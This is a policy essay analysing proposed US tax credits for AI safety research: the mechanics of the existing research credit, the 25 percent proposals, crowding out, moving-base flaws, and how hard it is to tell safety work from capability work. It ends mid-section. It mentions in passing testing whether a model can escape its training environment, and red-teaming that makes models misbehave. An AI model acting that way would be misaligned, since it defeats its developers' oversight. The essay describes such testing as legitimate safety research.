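# Tax credits for AI safety research and the problem of crowding out

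## How research tax credits work and how they treat AI research today

A research tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by an amount that grows with its research spending. The United States has had one since 1981, and many other countries have similar ones. These credits are general, so a drug maker, a car maker and an AI developer all claim under the same rules. Since 2025 several authors have proposed a separate credit for AI safety research, meaning research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. No such credit appears to be in force, so most of the evidence on what one would do comes from the general credits. The value of a safety credit would depend on how much new safety research it brought about and how much other research it displaced, an effect economists call crowding out.

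Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Training a model with ten times the computing power of its predecessor is clearly capability research, and so is finding a way to run an existing model on half the chips. Testing whether a model can break out of the sealed computer environment in which its developer trains it is clearly safety research, as is building a filter that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for a biological weapon. Plenty of work falls between the two, which makes the line hard to draw in law.

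### Why companies do too little research

The usual explanation for why companies do too little research is that they cannot keep all the value of what they discover. *Bad breaks*, a 2025 policy brief by Cowx, Rebecca Lester and Michelle Nessa for a Stanford institute, attributes the shortfall to the cost and risk of research and to the share of the benefits that goes to other companies once an innovation reaches the market. Suppose a project costs $70 million and will produce $100 million of value, of which the company can capture $60 million. The company will turn it down, although society would come out $30 million ahead. A subsidy of a little over $10 million would change the decision. The $40 million the company cannot capture is a positive externality, a benefit to people who pay nothing for it.

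Rivals can copy published safety techniques, as they can other research, but safety research also benefits people who aren't the developer's customers. Research that makes a model faster mostly benefits customers, who pay for the improvement. But if research makes a model less likely to help someone attack a hospital's network, the benefit goes to the hospital, which may never have bought anything from the developer and won't know that an attack was prevented. Haykel makes this argument in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has proposed a 25 percent credit. He adds that developers may believe safety work delays the release of their products.

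Developers do capture some of the benefit of safety research, because customers pay for reliable models and a developer whose model causes a disaster can expect lawsuits and lost contracts. The developer's share may be nearly all of the benefit when the research prevents an embarrassing chatbot reply, but it is smaller for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, since the company's loss stops at bankruptcy and other people bear the rest. The case for a special subsidy is therefore strongest for research on the worst outcomes and rather weak for safety work that also improves product quality. Haykel does not estimate the gap between the developer's benefit and society's.

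Competition probably widens this gap. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in 2026 to work on safety and security. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports the company's position that it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. OpenAI was arguing for common standards at the time and had reason to emphasize the loss. Still, if the account is even roughly right, developers face a loss that a tax credit would not offset, because a credit lowers the price of doing the research but does not replace the revenue a developer loses by waiting for the results.

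### Deductions, credits and the cost of a research dollar

Governments use two main tax tools to make research cheaper. A deduction reduces a company's taxable income, whereas a credit reduces the tax itself.

Take a company with $100 million of profit before research costs, which spends $10 million on research and pays tax at the US corporate rate of 21 percent. Deducting the $10 million saves it $2.1 million. A 25 percent credit on the same spending would take a further $2.5 million off the bill. (US law claws some of this back: a company that claims the existing research credit must either shrink its deduction by the amount of the credit or accept a credit 21 percent smaller. Either way, the company in the example would keep about $1.98 million of the $2.5 million.)

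A deduction or an ordinary credit saves a company money only when it owes tax. If the company had made a loss, the deduction would only add to the losses it can carry into later years, and the credit would also have to wait. With a refundable credit, the government would pay the $2.5 million in cash. The US research credit is not refundable, but under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), a company can use up to $500,000 of it a year against payroll taxes if it has gross receipts below $5 million and had none before the five-year period ending with the current tax year. A safety start-up with a dozen staff might qualify, but a large AI developer does not, even if it makes a loss.

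To compare one tax rule with another, economists use the user cost of research, which is what a dollar of research costs a company per year after tax, including the cost of the capital tied up in it. The standard formula is

u = (r + δ) × (1 − A) / (1 − τ)

Here r is the return investors require, δ is the rate at which the resulting knowledge loses its value, τ is the tax rate on profits, and A is the present value of the tax saved per dollar of research. The formula divides by 1 − τ because the company pays tax on whatever the research earns.

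With an immediate deduction and no credit, A equals τ, so the fraction is 1 and tax doesn't affect the decision. A 25 percent credit on every dollar, with the US rule that reduces the deduction, raises A to τ + 0.25 × (1 − τ) and lowers the fraction to 0.75. If investors require a 10 percent return and research loses 15 percent of its value a year (both illustrative figures), the user cost falls from 25 cents to 18.75 cents. If the law didn't reduce the deduction, the fraction would be 1 − 0.25/0.79, or about 0.68, and the user cost would be about 17 cents. The OECD's B-index, which underlies Cowx's comparison of countries, is this fraction. How strongly companies respond to a lower user cost is an empirical question.

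### What United States law offers an AI developer

Guenther (2022), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federal Research Tax Credit*, describes the deduction and the credit as two of the ways the federal government supports private research. The deduction is larger. By Cowx's figures, US corporations saved $69 billion through it in 2021 and claimed just over $32 billion in credits.

From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs over five years, with only 10 percent deductible in the first. Cowx and her co-authors report that the most research-intensive public companies in their sample cut research by 11.6 percent in the first year. Congress reversed this in July 2025. Under the new section 174A of the tax code (PolicyRisk, *§174A Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures*), a company deducts domestic research costs in the year it incurs them,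 for tax years beginning after December 31, 2024. Software development counts as research. Companies must still spread the costs of research abroad over 15 years (CustomsMobile, *§ 174. Amortization of research and experimental expenditures*), so a US developer gets slower tax relief for a safety team in London than for the same team in San Francisco.

Section 41 lets a company calculate the credit in two ways. Under the regular method, according to the current text at PolicyRisk's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, the credit is 20 percent of qualified research expenses (the costs the law lets a company count) above a base amount. The base amount is a fixed percentage of the company's average gross receipts over the previous four years, but at least half of the current year's qualified expenses. For a young developer, the fixed percentage starts at 3 percent. If its research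 spending is large relative to its past revenue, the base amount is therefore half of its qualified expenses, and the credit is 10 percent of those expenses.

The simplified method gives a company a credit worth 14 percent of the amount by which its qualified expenses this year exceed half its average for the previous three years. A company with no such expenses in any one of those three years gets 6 percent of this year's total instead. A developer that spent $40 million, $60 million and $100 million in the last three years, and $160 million this year, would subtract half the average, $33.3 million, and receive about $17.7 million. A company that spends $100 million every year still receives $7 million a year.

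When a credit's base moves with past spending, extra research this year reduces the credit in later years. Here, an extra dollar of research earns 14 cents this year but raises the base by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduces later credits by 7 cents in total. Before discounting, the true incentive on the extra dollar is about 7 percent, well below both the headline rate and the 25 percent in the example above.

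The credit's value to AI developers also depends on which costs qualify. Wages for doing, supervising or directly supporting the research count. Under GovInfo's official print of *§ 41. Credit for increasing research activities*, a company can count all of an employee's qualifying wages if substantially all of that person's work qualifies. Payments to outside researchers generally count at 65 percent. Payments to another party for the right to use computers can also count, but the IRS instructions require that the computers be located off the company's premises and that the company be neither their operator nor their primary user. Renting part of a public cloud should therefore qualify, but it is doubtful that renting a whole data center for exclusive use would. Chips that the developer owns don't count as supplies, because they are depreciable property. A business that spends most of its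 research budget on computing may therefore get no credit for much of that spending.

### The four-part test

The IRS describes the definition of qualified research as a four-part test:

- The costs must be domestic research costs under section 174A.
- The purpose of the work must be to discover information that is technological in nature.
- The company must intend to use that information for a new or improved "business component", which means a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells, leases, licenses or uses in its business.
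- Substantially all of the activities must belong to a process of experimentation that relates to a new or improved function, performance, or reliability or quality.

The Treasury regulation on eCFR, *§ 1.41-4 Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, defines "substantially all" as at least 80 percent of the research activities on a component, measured by cost or another reasonable method. A process of experimentation means evaluating alternatives for achieving a result when it is uncertain at the outset whether or how the result can be achieved, or what the right design is. Research that relies on computer science counts as technological. Research can qualify even if it fails or adds nothing to what experts in the field already know.

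The definition does not distinguish safety research from capability research. Making a model refuse dangerous requests more consistently counts as improving its reliability or quality, and making it better at mathematics counts as improving its performance, so both earn the same rate. A developer that moves ten researchers from the mathematics project to the refusal project keeps the same credit, as long as both projects pass the test. Work that a regulator requires can also qualify. In one of the regulation's examples, a car maker qualifies for redesigning a hood to meet government fuel economy rules.

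In practice, though, the exclusions affect safety work more. Section 41 excludes research after commercial production begins, routine quality-control testing, research in the social sciences, arts or humanities, research outside the United States, and research to the extent that someone else funds it. Much safety work comes close to one of these categories. Four activities show how the rules apply, though these are interpretations of the text, and a court might decide a particular case differently.

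Training a larger model meets the credit's requirements most easily. The model is a product for sale or license, and its designers do not know beforehand which architecture or mixture of data will work best, so they run experiments to find out. The final training run is less certain to qualify. If the design is settled by then, the run may look more like production than experimentation, and because the 80 percent rule can be measured by cost, one very expensive run could disqualify the whole model. The company could then claim the credit for a narrower part of the project, since the regulation allows the test to be applied to a subset of the component that does pass.

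Experiments in interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer) are technological enough for the credit, and nothing in the definition requires the company to keep its results secret. Whether the research qualifies therefore depends on the business component. A developer that means to use its findings to make its own models more reliable has a good claim even if it publishes them, but a laboratory that sells nothing and wants only to understand how such systems work has none. However, a corporation that pays a university in cash, under a written agreement, for basic research with no specific commercial objective can earn a 20 percent credit on part of the payment, which is at most half for a company founded after 1983.

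Whether the credit covers red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can be made to misbehave, depends heavily on timing. Before release, red-teaming can count as one step in the experiments that shape the model. After release, it may fall under the exclusion for research after commercial production, which expressly covers "debugging flaws in a business component." Repeated standard tests may also be excluded as routine quality control. A developer could argue that it is working on the next model, or on a new filter that counts as a separate component, and sometimes that will be true. Drug makers don't need such arguments when they run clinical tests of new uses for an approved drug, because the regulation makes an exception for those tests. It seems odd that the credit is least likely to support testing of a model that millions of people already use, where an undiscovered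 flaw does the most harm.

Policy research fails almost every part of the test. A study of how governments should license AI systems is social science, is not technological in the test's sense, and does not improve a product.

Software that a company builds for its own general and administrative functions must meet a higher standard of innovation to qualify for the credit. The regulation lists risk management, government compliance and security services among those functions, and a system for monitoring a developer's own AI agents might fall into one of these categories. Software for use in qualified research is exempt from the higher standard, so the same monitoring system could be subject to different rules depending on whether it monitors experiments or everyday office work.

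### What developers spend on safety

The size of any subsidy should depend on how much safety research developers already do, but the public evidence on this is poor. Haykel writes that developers invest substantially more capital in capability than in safety, but he gives no figures. The best-documented case is one company's promise about computing.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which was to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems far more capable than people within four years. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, recorded the company's commitment to give the team 20 percent of its computing. Less than a year later the team was gone. Fortune (2024) reported, on the word of about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget never came close to 20 percent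 and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a more exact figure from The New Yorker: 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. (Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote the original article, which thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, discusses.)

These reports broadly agree, but they rely largely on unnamed sources, and the promise was vague. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent a year for four years. If the 1 to 2 percent is a yearly share, the team received at most a tenth of what it was promised on the first reading and two fifths on the second. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed the promise to at least 20 percent of computing for safety efforts "across the entire company", which could include much more than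 one team's research. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quoted his words but then described the commitment as "up to 20%", which makes the minimum a maximum.

Newer figures measure other kinds of spending. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, which brought the fund's total to more than £27 million, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That money goes to outside researchers, so it reveals little about OpenAI's own budget. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes a pledge for health research and for easing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. Counting teams is no more reliable. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported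 that when OpenAI broke up this later team, it moved all seven members to other teams, and they may have taken some of their work with them.

Part of what a developer gives up for safety would not appear in a research budget. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet the company's safety standards. Such delays may cost more than the salaries of everyone who works on safety, but tax returns don't record them.

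Tax returns will not reliably show how much AI developers spend on safety research. For tax years beginning after 2025, the IRS will require many claimants to break down their qualified expenses by business component, covering at least 80 percent of the total or the 50 largest components. The form sorts components into products, processes and "all others". A developer that lists its newest model as a product will report one set of figures for it, which will combine spending on making the model more capable with spending on making it safer.

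## The proposed safety credits and how they would be calculated

A credit reserved for safety research would give developers a reason to report that research separately. Two American proposals describe such a credit, one published by an advocacy group in March 2025 and the other by two law professors in 2026. Both describe the credit's purpose in more detail than its formula. But the formula Congress wrote could determine whether a credit with a headline rate of 25 percent paid a developer 25 cents or a little over 2 cents for an extra dollar of safety research.

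### The 25 percent credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo, proposes a 25 percent credit for AI security research and "responsible development", to complement the general research credit. Eight areas qualify: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. Work on keeping a powerful model under human control would therefore get the same rate as work on how people collaborate with a chatbot, although the case for subsidizing the first is much stronger.

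To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them, and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it assesses its models' risks and protects against them. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions.

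In his longer account of the proposal, Haykel limits the credit to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable ones, and have safety research programs. A start-up that builds testing tools for other companies' models would get nothing, however useful its research. He also asks for more in the public document, which he calls a Preparedness Framework. It must state what the developer will do if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks when he wrote.

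The memo recommends that the credit expire after ten years, which would give developers time to plan and Congress a reason to review it. Ten years is generous compared with the general research credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax Credit* (2016) describes that credit as temporary from 1981 until 2015. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Policy* (2009) reports that Congress had extended it 13 times by 2009, often retroactively. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, complained that Congress kept tinkering with the credit instead of providing one that would last as long as companies' research plans.

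### A credit for developers, a credit for customers and a clawback

*Racing to Safety* (2026), by the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, also starts from the imbalance in AI laboratories' spending, and puts spending on capability at tens to hundreds of times spending on safety. The paper proposes using the tax code to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. It would create a credit for safety research, offer incentives to customers who buy secure AI products, and recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

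The article grew out of a 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, describes its research incentive as a mixture of credits, faster deductions and direct subsidies. Developers would earn these through verifiable spending, such as on alignment research, testing against attacks, interpretability work and training staff in secure design. The professors proposed starting with broad categories and refining them later, because they thought that waiting for perfect measures of safety would favor capability research. When the draft appeared, an immediate deduction for safety work alone would have given it an advantage over other research. All domestic research now gets that deduction, so the main ways left to favor safety are a credit or an extra deduction.

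The customer credit would go to buyers of certified AI services rather than to developers. Arbel's essay *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a 10 percent credit on each token (the small units of text by which providers bill) that a customer buys. At that rate, a business that spends $1 million a year on a certified model would save $100,000 in tax, and the developer would gain through extra sales or higher prices. Certification would cover properties such as resistance to attacks and safeguards against misuse. The website summary of Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) calls the measure an "AI Reliability Credit" and compares it to tax incentives for energy efficiency.

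Arbel sees the customer credit as a way to influence foreign developers, who would need the certificate to compete for American customers. That is an advantage over a research credit, since the current general research credit excludes research done abroad. But the customer credit's cost would depend on sales. If American customers bought $50 billion of certified services a year, a 10 percent credit would cost up to $5 billion, regardless of how much research the developers had done to earn their certificates.

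The treatment of unsafe developers changed most between the draft and the article. The draft's abstract, which TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* reprints, lists escalating tax penalties for non-compliance as a separate measure, with the revenue going to public safety research. Narotzki explains that these penalties included surcharges on companies that deploy systems causing foreseeable harm, and recapture of benefits after a serious safety failure. The published article's abstract mentions recapture but no separate penalties. It also gives more weight to competition with China, and says traditional regulation is largely unavailable because policymakers believe it would hold back only American companies.

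Unlike a surcharge, which can apply to any developer, recapture can apply only to developers that have received a tax benefit. If the law recaptured only the safety credit, a reckless developer could avoid recapture by never claiming the credit, and a careful one would value the credit less because it might lose it later. Recapturing the ordinary research credit and deduction as well would put far more money at stake, and would also effectively make the measure a penalty.

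Economic theory offers some support for both approaches. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which a company sells other businesses access to a language model, and those businesses bear costs when the language model is unsafe. In this market, subsidies increase safety investment and profits but require public money. Audits and fines also increase safety investment, without additional funds, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and so might slow adoption. The paper assumes that the businesses buying access are all alike, so it cannot show which would gain or lose most.

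### What Congress has done

No legislature appears to have taken up a credit for AI safety research. In March 2025 Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget reconciliation package. The group reasoned that lawmakers who did not want new AI rules might accept a financial incentive. The package became law in July without the credit. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress later wrote that the law had shifted after-tax returns towards research, investment and start-ups, but this applied to research in general.

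Some later bills have similar names or subjects. The *AI Workforce Training Act*, H.R. 7576 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a 30 percent credit for teaching employees to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee. A course in AI ethics could qualify, but research could not. The contents page of Representative Ted Lieu's April draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists cybersecurity education for employees under a "New Collar Jobs Tax Credit".

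The most ambitious federal proposal in this field relies on direct spending and oversight. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a discussion draft that would authorize $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. FedScoop does not mention a tax credit.

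Members of Congress sometimes propose tax credits for research on a single subject. A bill that Representative Joseph Neguse introduced in July 2025 would give small businesses a 10 percent credit for research on preventing or treating harm from fentanyl, methamphetamine and other dangerous drugs (congress.wiki, 2025). After five years, the GAO would report on how much credit companies had used and what research it had supported. A safety credit could take the same form, although safety research would be harder to define than drug research, which a bill can identify by naming the substances.

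### Money for companies that already have money

Arbel argues that a tax subsidy of a few million dollars could influence AI developers even though they have raised enormous sums from investors, because the problem is how they allocate money rather than a shortage of it. He points to the tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. The companies that claimed it were already well funded, and in his view the credit changed where they spent their next dollar. He argues that a safety credit would do the same when a research director decides which project gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. As an example, he cites OpenAI's superalignment team and the computing power it reportedly never received.

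Arbel is right that a rich company can respond to a credit. Like a poor company, it compares the returns on its projects, and a credit raises the return on some of them. But his example is a hard case for the credit because chips were scarce. A developer that gives a chip to its safety team loses the capability research it could have run on that chip, which may be worth much more than the chip's accounting cost.

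Suppose an hour on a chip costs the developer $2, and the developer values an hour of capability research at $5 and an hour of safety research at $3. A 25 percent credit on the $2 raises the value of the safety research by 50 cents, to $3.50, so the developer still uses the chip for capability research. The credit changes the decision only if the developer values the safety research at more than $4.50 without it. If the safety credit used the general credit's list of eligible costs, a developer that owned its chips might not receive the 50 cents. The argument for the credit is stronger for engineers, since their wages count in full, but good engineers, like chips, are scarce.

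A credit that works by changing which projects a developer funds can affect only those that are close to being chosen, and its effect depends on how much it pays for each additional dollar spent on safety research. If that amount is small, a developer could receive a large credit every year and still have almost no reason to do more.

### A credit or an exemption?

Haykel illustrates the 2025 proposal with a fictional developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Matrix owes $210 million at the 21 percent corporate rate. A credit for 25 percent of its research spending would be worth $10 million and reduce its tax to $200 million.

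But Haykel describes the $10 million as the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. Exempting $10 million would reduce its taxable income to $990 million and its tax bill to $207.9 million. Matrix would save $2.1 million, or 5.25 percent of what it spent on the research. To save $10 million, it would have to exempt about $47.6 million, which is more than its whole safety budget.

The memo calls the measure a tax credit, and Haykel offers the exemption only as an example of how to apply it, so the proposal is probably for a true credit. But a bill that followed his example literally would deliver about a fifth of the headline rate.

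*Tax incentives for AI safety*, a rough sketch on the LessWrong forum, considers another form, in which a developer deducts an extra 50 percent of its safety costs. At a 21 percent tax rate, the extra deduction is worth twice as much as Haykel's exemption, though the sketch's author did not think the idea promising. The table compares these options for Matrix, excluding the ordinary deduction it would get anyway.

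| Form of the benefit | Tax saved on $40 million of research | Share of the spending |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent credit | $10 million | 25 percent |
| 25 percent credit, with the ordinary deduction reduced by the amount of the credit | $7.9 million | 19.75 percent |
| Extra deduction of 50 percent of the spending | $4.2 million | 10.5 percent |
| Exemption of income equal to 25 percent of the spending | $2.1 million | 5.25 percent |

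The memo does not specify whether Matrix could also claim the general research credit on the same wages. Drafters usually address this with a clause like the one in H.R. 7576, which denies any other credit or deduction for a training expense, up to the amount of the training credit. Without such a clause, a company could claim two credits and a deduction for the same safety researcher's salary.

### Which dollars earn the credit

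The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal requires a developer to spend more than it did the year before, but is unclear about which dollars earn the credit. Haykel says the requirement makes the credit reward new investment instead of subsidizing existing investment, which suggests that only the increase counts. Yet he gives Matrix a credit of 25 percent of its whole $40 million. Whether the credit applies to the full amount or only the increase affects both its cost and the incentive it creates.

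The simplest credit has no base and pays 25 cents on every dollar of research. Matrix gets its $10 million, and an extra dollar of research earns the full 25 cents. But most of the money pays for research Matrix would have done anyway. GAO illustrates this with a company that would spend $1,000 on research without any subsidy and spends another $100 because of a 20 percent credit. A credit on all of its spending costs the government $220. A credit only on spending above a base of $1,000 would provide the same incentive for $20.

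The law could instead pay 25 percent of all spending, but only if the developer exceeds last year's total. This fits both the rule and the Matrix example, but it creates a cliff. If Matrix spent $40 million last year, it would get nothing for spending exactly $40 million this year, but slightly more than $10 million if it spent one dollar more.

A cliff like this would discourage modest cuts. If Matrix had planned to spend between $30 million and $40 million this year, it could reduce its net cost to about $30 million by spending just over $40 million and collecting the credit. It would also have a strong reason to bring a January invoice forward into December, or to describe an ordinary engineering project as safety research. The rule would penalize uneven spending too. A developer that spent $60 million in a year with one very large experiment, and then returned to $40 million, would lose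 the whole credit in the second year, even if it had never spent as much as $40 million before the experiment.

The third possibility is to pay 25 percent only on spending above last year's. If Matrix spent $36 million last year and $40 million this year, it would receive $1 million. The government would no longer be paying for the first $36 million. But this credit has the same weakness as the simplified method of the general credit, and to a greater degree, because all of this year's spending becomes next year's base.

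An extra dollar of research this year earns 25 cents. It also raises next year's base by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. If c is the rate of the credit and r is the discount rate, the extra dollar is worth

c − c / (1 + r) = c × r / (1 + r)

With a 25 percent credit and a 10 percent discount rate, this comes to about 2.3 cents. In effect, the government lends Matrix 25 cents for a year without interest. A permanent increase in the safety budget earns no more credit per dollar, because Matrix receives 25 cents for the first extra dollar and nothing for the extra dollar it spends in each later year.

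This calculation assumes that Matrix exceeds its base in both years. If Matrix expects to cut its safety research next year, the higher base costs it nothing and it keeps the full 25 cents. If Matrix is below its base this year but expects to be above it next year, an extra dollar of research this year earns no credit and reduces its later credit by 25 cents. The credit would therefore reward a temporary increase in research more than a lasting one, and it would give a developer that had cut its safety research a reason to postpone rebuilding it.

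### How the United States dealt with the same flaw

The general research credit had this problem from the start. In 1981 Congress set the rate at 25 percent and the base at the company's average research spending over the previous three years, or half of the current year's spending if that was higher. For a company using the three-year average, an extra dollar of research raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduced the credit in those years. At a 10 percent discount rate, the net credit for the extra dollar was worth about 4.3 cents.

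Estimates from company data are close to this or lower. Hall calculated that the effective rate for American manufacturers was about 4 percent for much of the 1980s, when the statutory rate was between 20 and 25 percent, and she attributed the gap mainly to the moving base. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending* puts the early incentive at less than a tenth of the 25 percent statutory rate. Part of the difference arose because companies without taxable profit could not use their credits immediately. A safety credit on spending above last year's level would be weaker than the 1981 credit, because a one-year base catches up with spending sooner than a three-year average.

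GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* recommended replacing the moving average with a fixed base that would grow with the national economy or another index. In 1989, Congress adopted a related solution that the regular method still uses, setting the base at a fixed percentage of a company's revenue. For an established company, that percentage was the share of revenue it had spent on research in the mid-1980s. Extra research no longer raised a company's later base, but companies held at the minimum base earned only half the statutory rate on each extra dollar of research.

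*Structural Change in the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit* (Gupta, Schmidt and Hwang, 2011) found that fewer companies were eligible after the reform introduced the new base, but that eligibility rose in high-tech industries relative to others. A fixed base also goes out of date. GAO found that by 2009 some companies received no credit while others earned up to 13 percent on additional research, and that a substantial part of the money rewarded research companies would have done anyway. GAO blamed this largely on a base that still depended on companies' spending in the 1980s.

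### When safety budgets grow anyway

A base set at last year's spending is even less suitable for a fast-growing industry. A developer's total research budget might triple from $2 billion to $6 billion while its safety budget rises from $40 million to $60 million, so that safety falls from 2 percent of research to 1 percent. The developer would still receive $5 million from a credit on the excess over last year's level, or $15 million if exceeding that level earned it a credit on all its safety spending. It might have increased the safety budget by the same $20 million without any subsidy, because it had more models to test.

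Linking the base to the growth of the economy would not help much. If Congress set the base at $40 million and the economy grew by 5 percent a year, the base would be about $51 million after five years. A safety budget that started at $40 million and doubled every year would by then have reached $1.28 billion. The base would exclude only 4 percent of that budget, so the credit would cost almost as much as one with no base.

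The 1989 approach suggests a better base, one that grows with the developer but that safety research barely affects. One option is a fixed percentage of total research spending. At half a percent, the developer with a $6 billion research budget would have a base of $30 million. It would receive 25 percent of the remaining $30 million of its safety spending, or $7.5 million. An extra dollar of safety research would earn nearly the full 25 cents, because it would raise the base by only half a cent.

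Choosing the percentage would be difficult. At 2 percent, the same developer would have a base of $120 million and would earn nothing for an extra dollar beyond its $60 million, so the credit would give the least incentive to developers that neglect safety. Basing each developer's percentage on its own history would avoid this, but a developer that had neglected safety in the base years would then receive a larger credit than one that had always taken it seriously. Congress would also have to choose base years that ended before it announced the credit. Otherwise, developers would gain by delaying safety research until the base was set.

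### Developers with no taxable profit

Matrix earns $1 billion before tax, but a developer that spends everything it earns on chips and staff may owe no corporate tax. The immediate deduction for research makes this more likely. Neither an ordinary credit nor an exemption would then help it until it became profitable. To address this, Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be "refundable, transferable, or tradeable."

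A refund is the most direct solution, since Matrix would receive its full $10 million straight away. A transferable credit would let Matrix sell its claim to a profitable company. If the buyer paid 90 cents on the dollar, Matrix would receive $9 million and the buyer would gain $1 million, while the cost to the government would still be $10 million. Selling the credit wastes some of the subsidy, but lawmakers who dislike sending checks to AI companies might find a transferable credit easier to support.

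Without either option, the developer has to save the credit for later. Hall notes that in the 1980s companies could carry unused research credits back three years and forward fifteen. At a 10 percent discount rate, a $10 million credit that waits five years is worth about $6.2 million.

A delay in using the credit weakens the incentive more when the credit covers only spending above last year's level. An extra dollar of spending earns 25 cents of credit this year but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. If the developer has no taxable profit this year, it cannot use the 25 cents until next year at the earliest. By then the reduction cancels it, and the developer loses even the 2.3-cent gain. It therefore has no tax reason to do additional safety research, although it may be building up a large balance of credits for research it had already planned.

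The remaining option is to let a company use the credit against payroll tax, which any company with employees owes even when it makes a loss. The general credit allows this only for small, young companies and only up to $500,000 a year, or 5 percent of Matrix's credit. Congress could raise these limits for safety research, but the offset could not exceed the payroll tax a developer owes. That tax may be small compared with the developer's research budget if most of the budget goes to computing.

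## Telling safety research from capability research

The law would need a test for which research earns a safety credit, whatever formula Congress chose. Arbel offers Volvo as a model for AI developers because it invested in seat belts while its competitors pursued horsepower and engine efficiency. Seat belts are easy to distinguish from engine improvements, so a tax credit for car safety would have been fairly easy to write. But in AI, a change that makes a model less likely to cause harm often makes it more useful as well.

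### A safety method that became a product

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the Alignment Forum. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align an AI system involved having people judge its actions and training it on their judgments. Most researchers then considered this too expensive to be practical. He also expected problems with the method, because people cannot reliably judge the consequences of everything a model does, but he believed researchers could not study those problems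 productively until somebody had built the basic version.

The basic version then became part of ChatGPT. A critic in the comments argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that the product's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capability research. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it economically unviable because it behaved so badly. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, though that was another commenter's guess. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress towards advanced AI by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to 16.

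A tax inspector could not settle that argument, because it depends on what other companies would have done. But Christiano did not regard all RLHF research as alignment research. He wanted each project to address an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers that its overseers cannot catch. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) draw a similar distinction in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They point out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on people's preferences about summaries or computer code can amount to making it more intelligent.

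Suppose a developer spends $20 million on RLHF for a new model, and a fifth of the comparisons concern dangerous requests while the rest concern the quality of the code the model writes. The same staff, software and training run serve both purposes. A 25 percent credit would be worth $5 million if all RLHF counts as safety research, $1 million if only the comparisons about dangerous requests count, and nothing if the law treats the whole project as product development.

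### Topics, purposes, teams and exclusions

The draft wordings in this section are illustrations and do not come from any bill.

The simplest statute would list topics, for example *research on the alignment, robustness, interpretability or security of an AI system*. The American proposal for a 25 percent credit does this, and Haykel describes its choice of eight areas as expansive. Each area has a one-line definition, and small changes in wording matter. The original memo by Americans for Responsible Innovation defined fairness research as methods for identifying and reducing discriminatory outcomes. Haykel's later account defines it as "Methods for ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits." Making a chatbot as good in Hindi as in English would fit the later definition, although the work might consist mostly of adding training data to make the model more capable. Similarly, a better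 layout for a coding assistant could qualify as research on human-AI collaboration, another of the listed areas.

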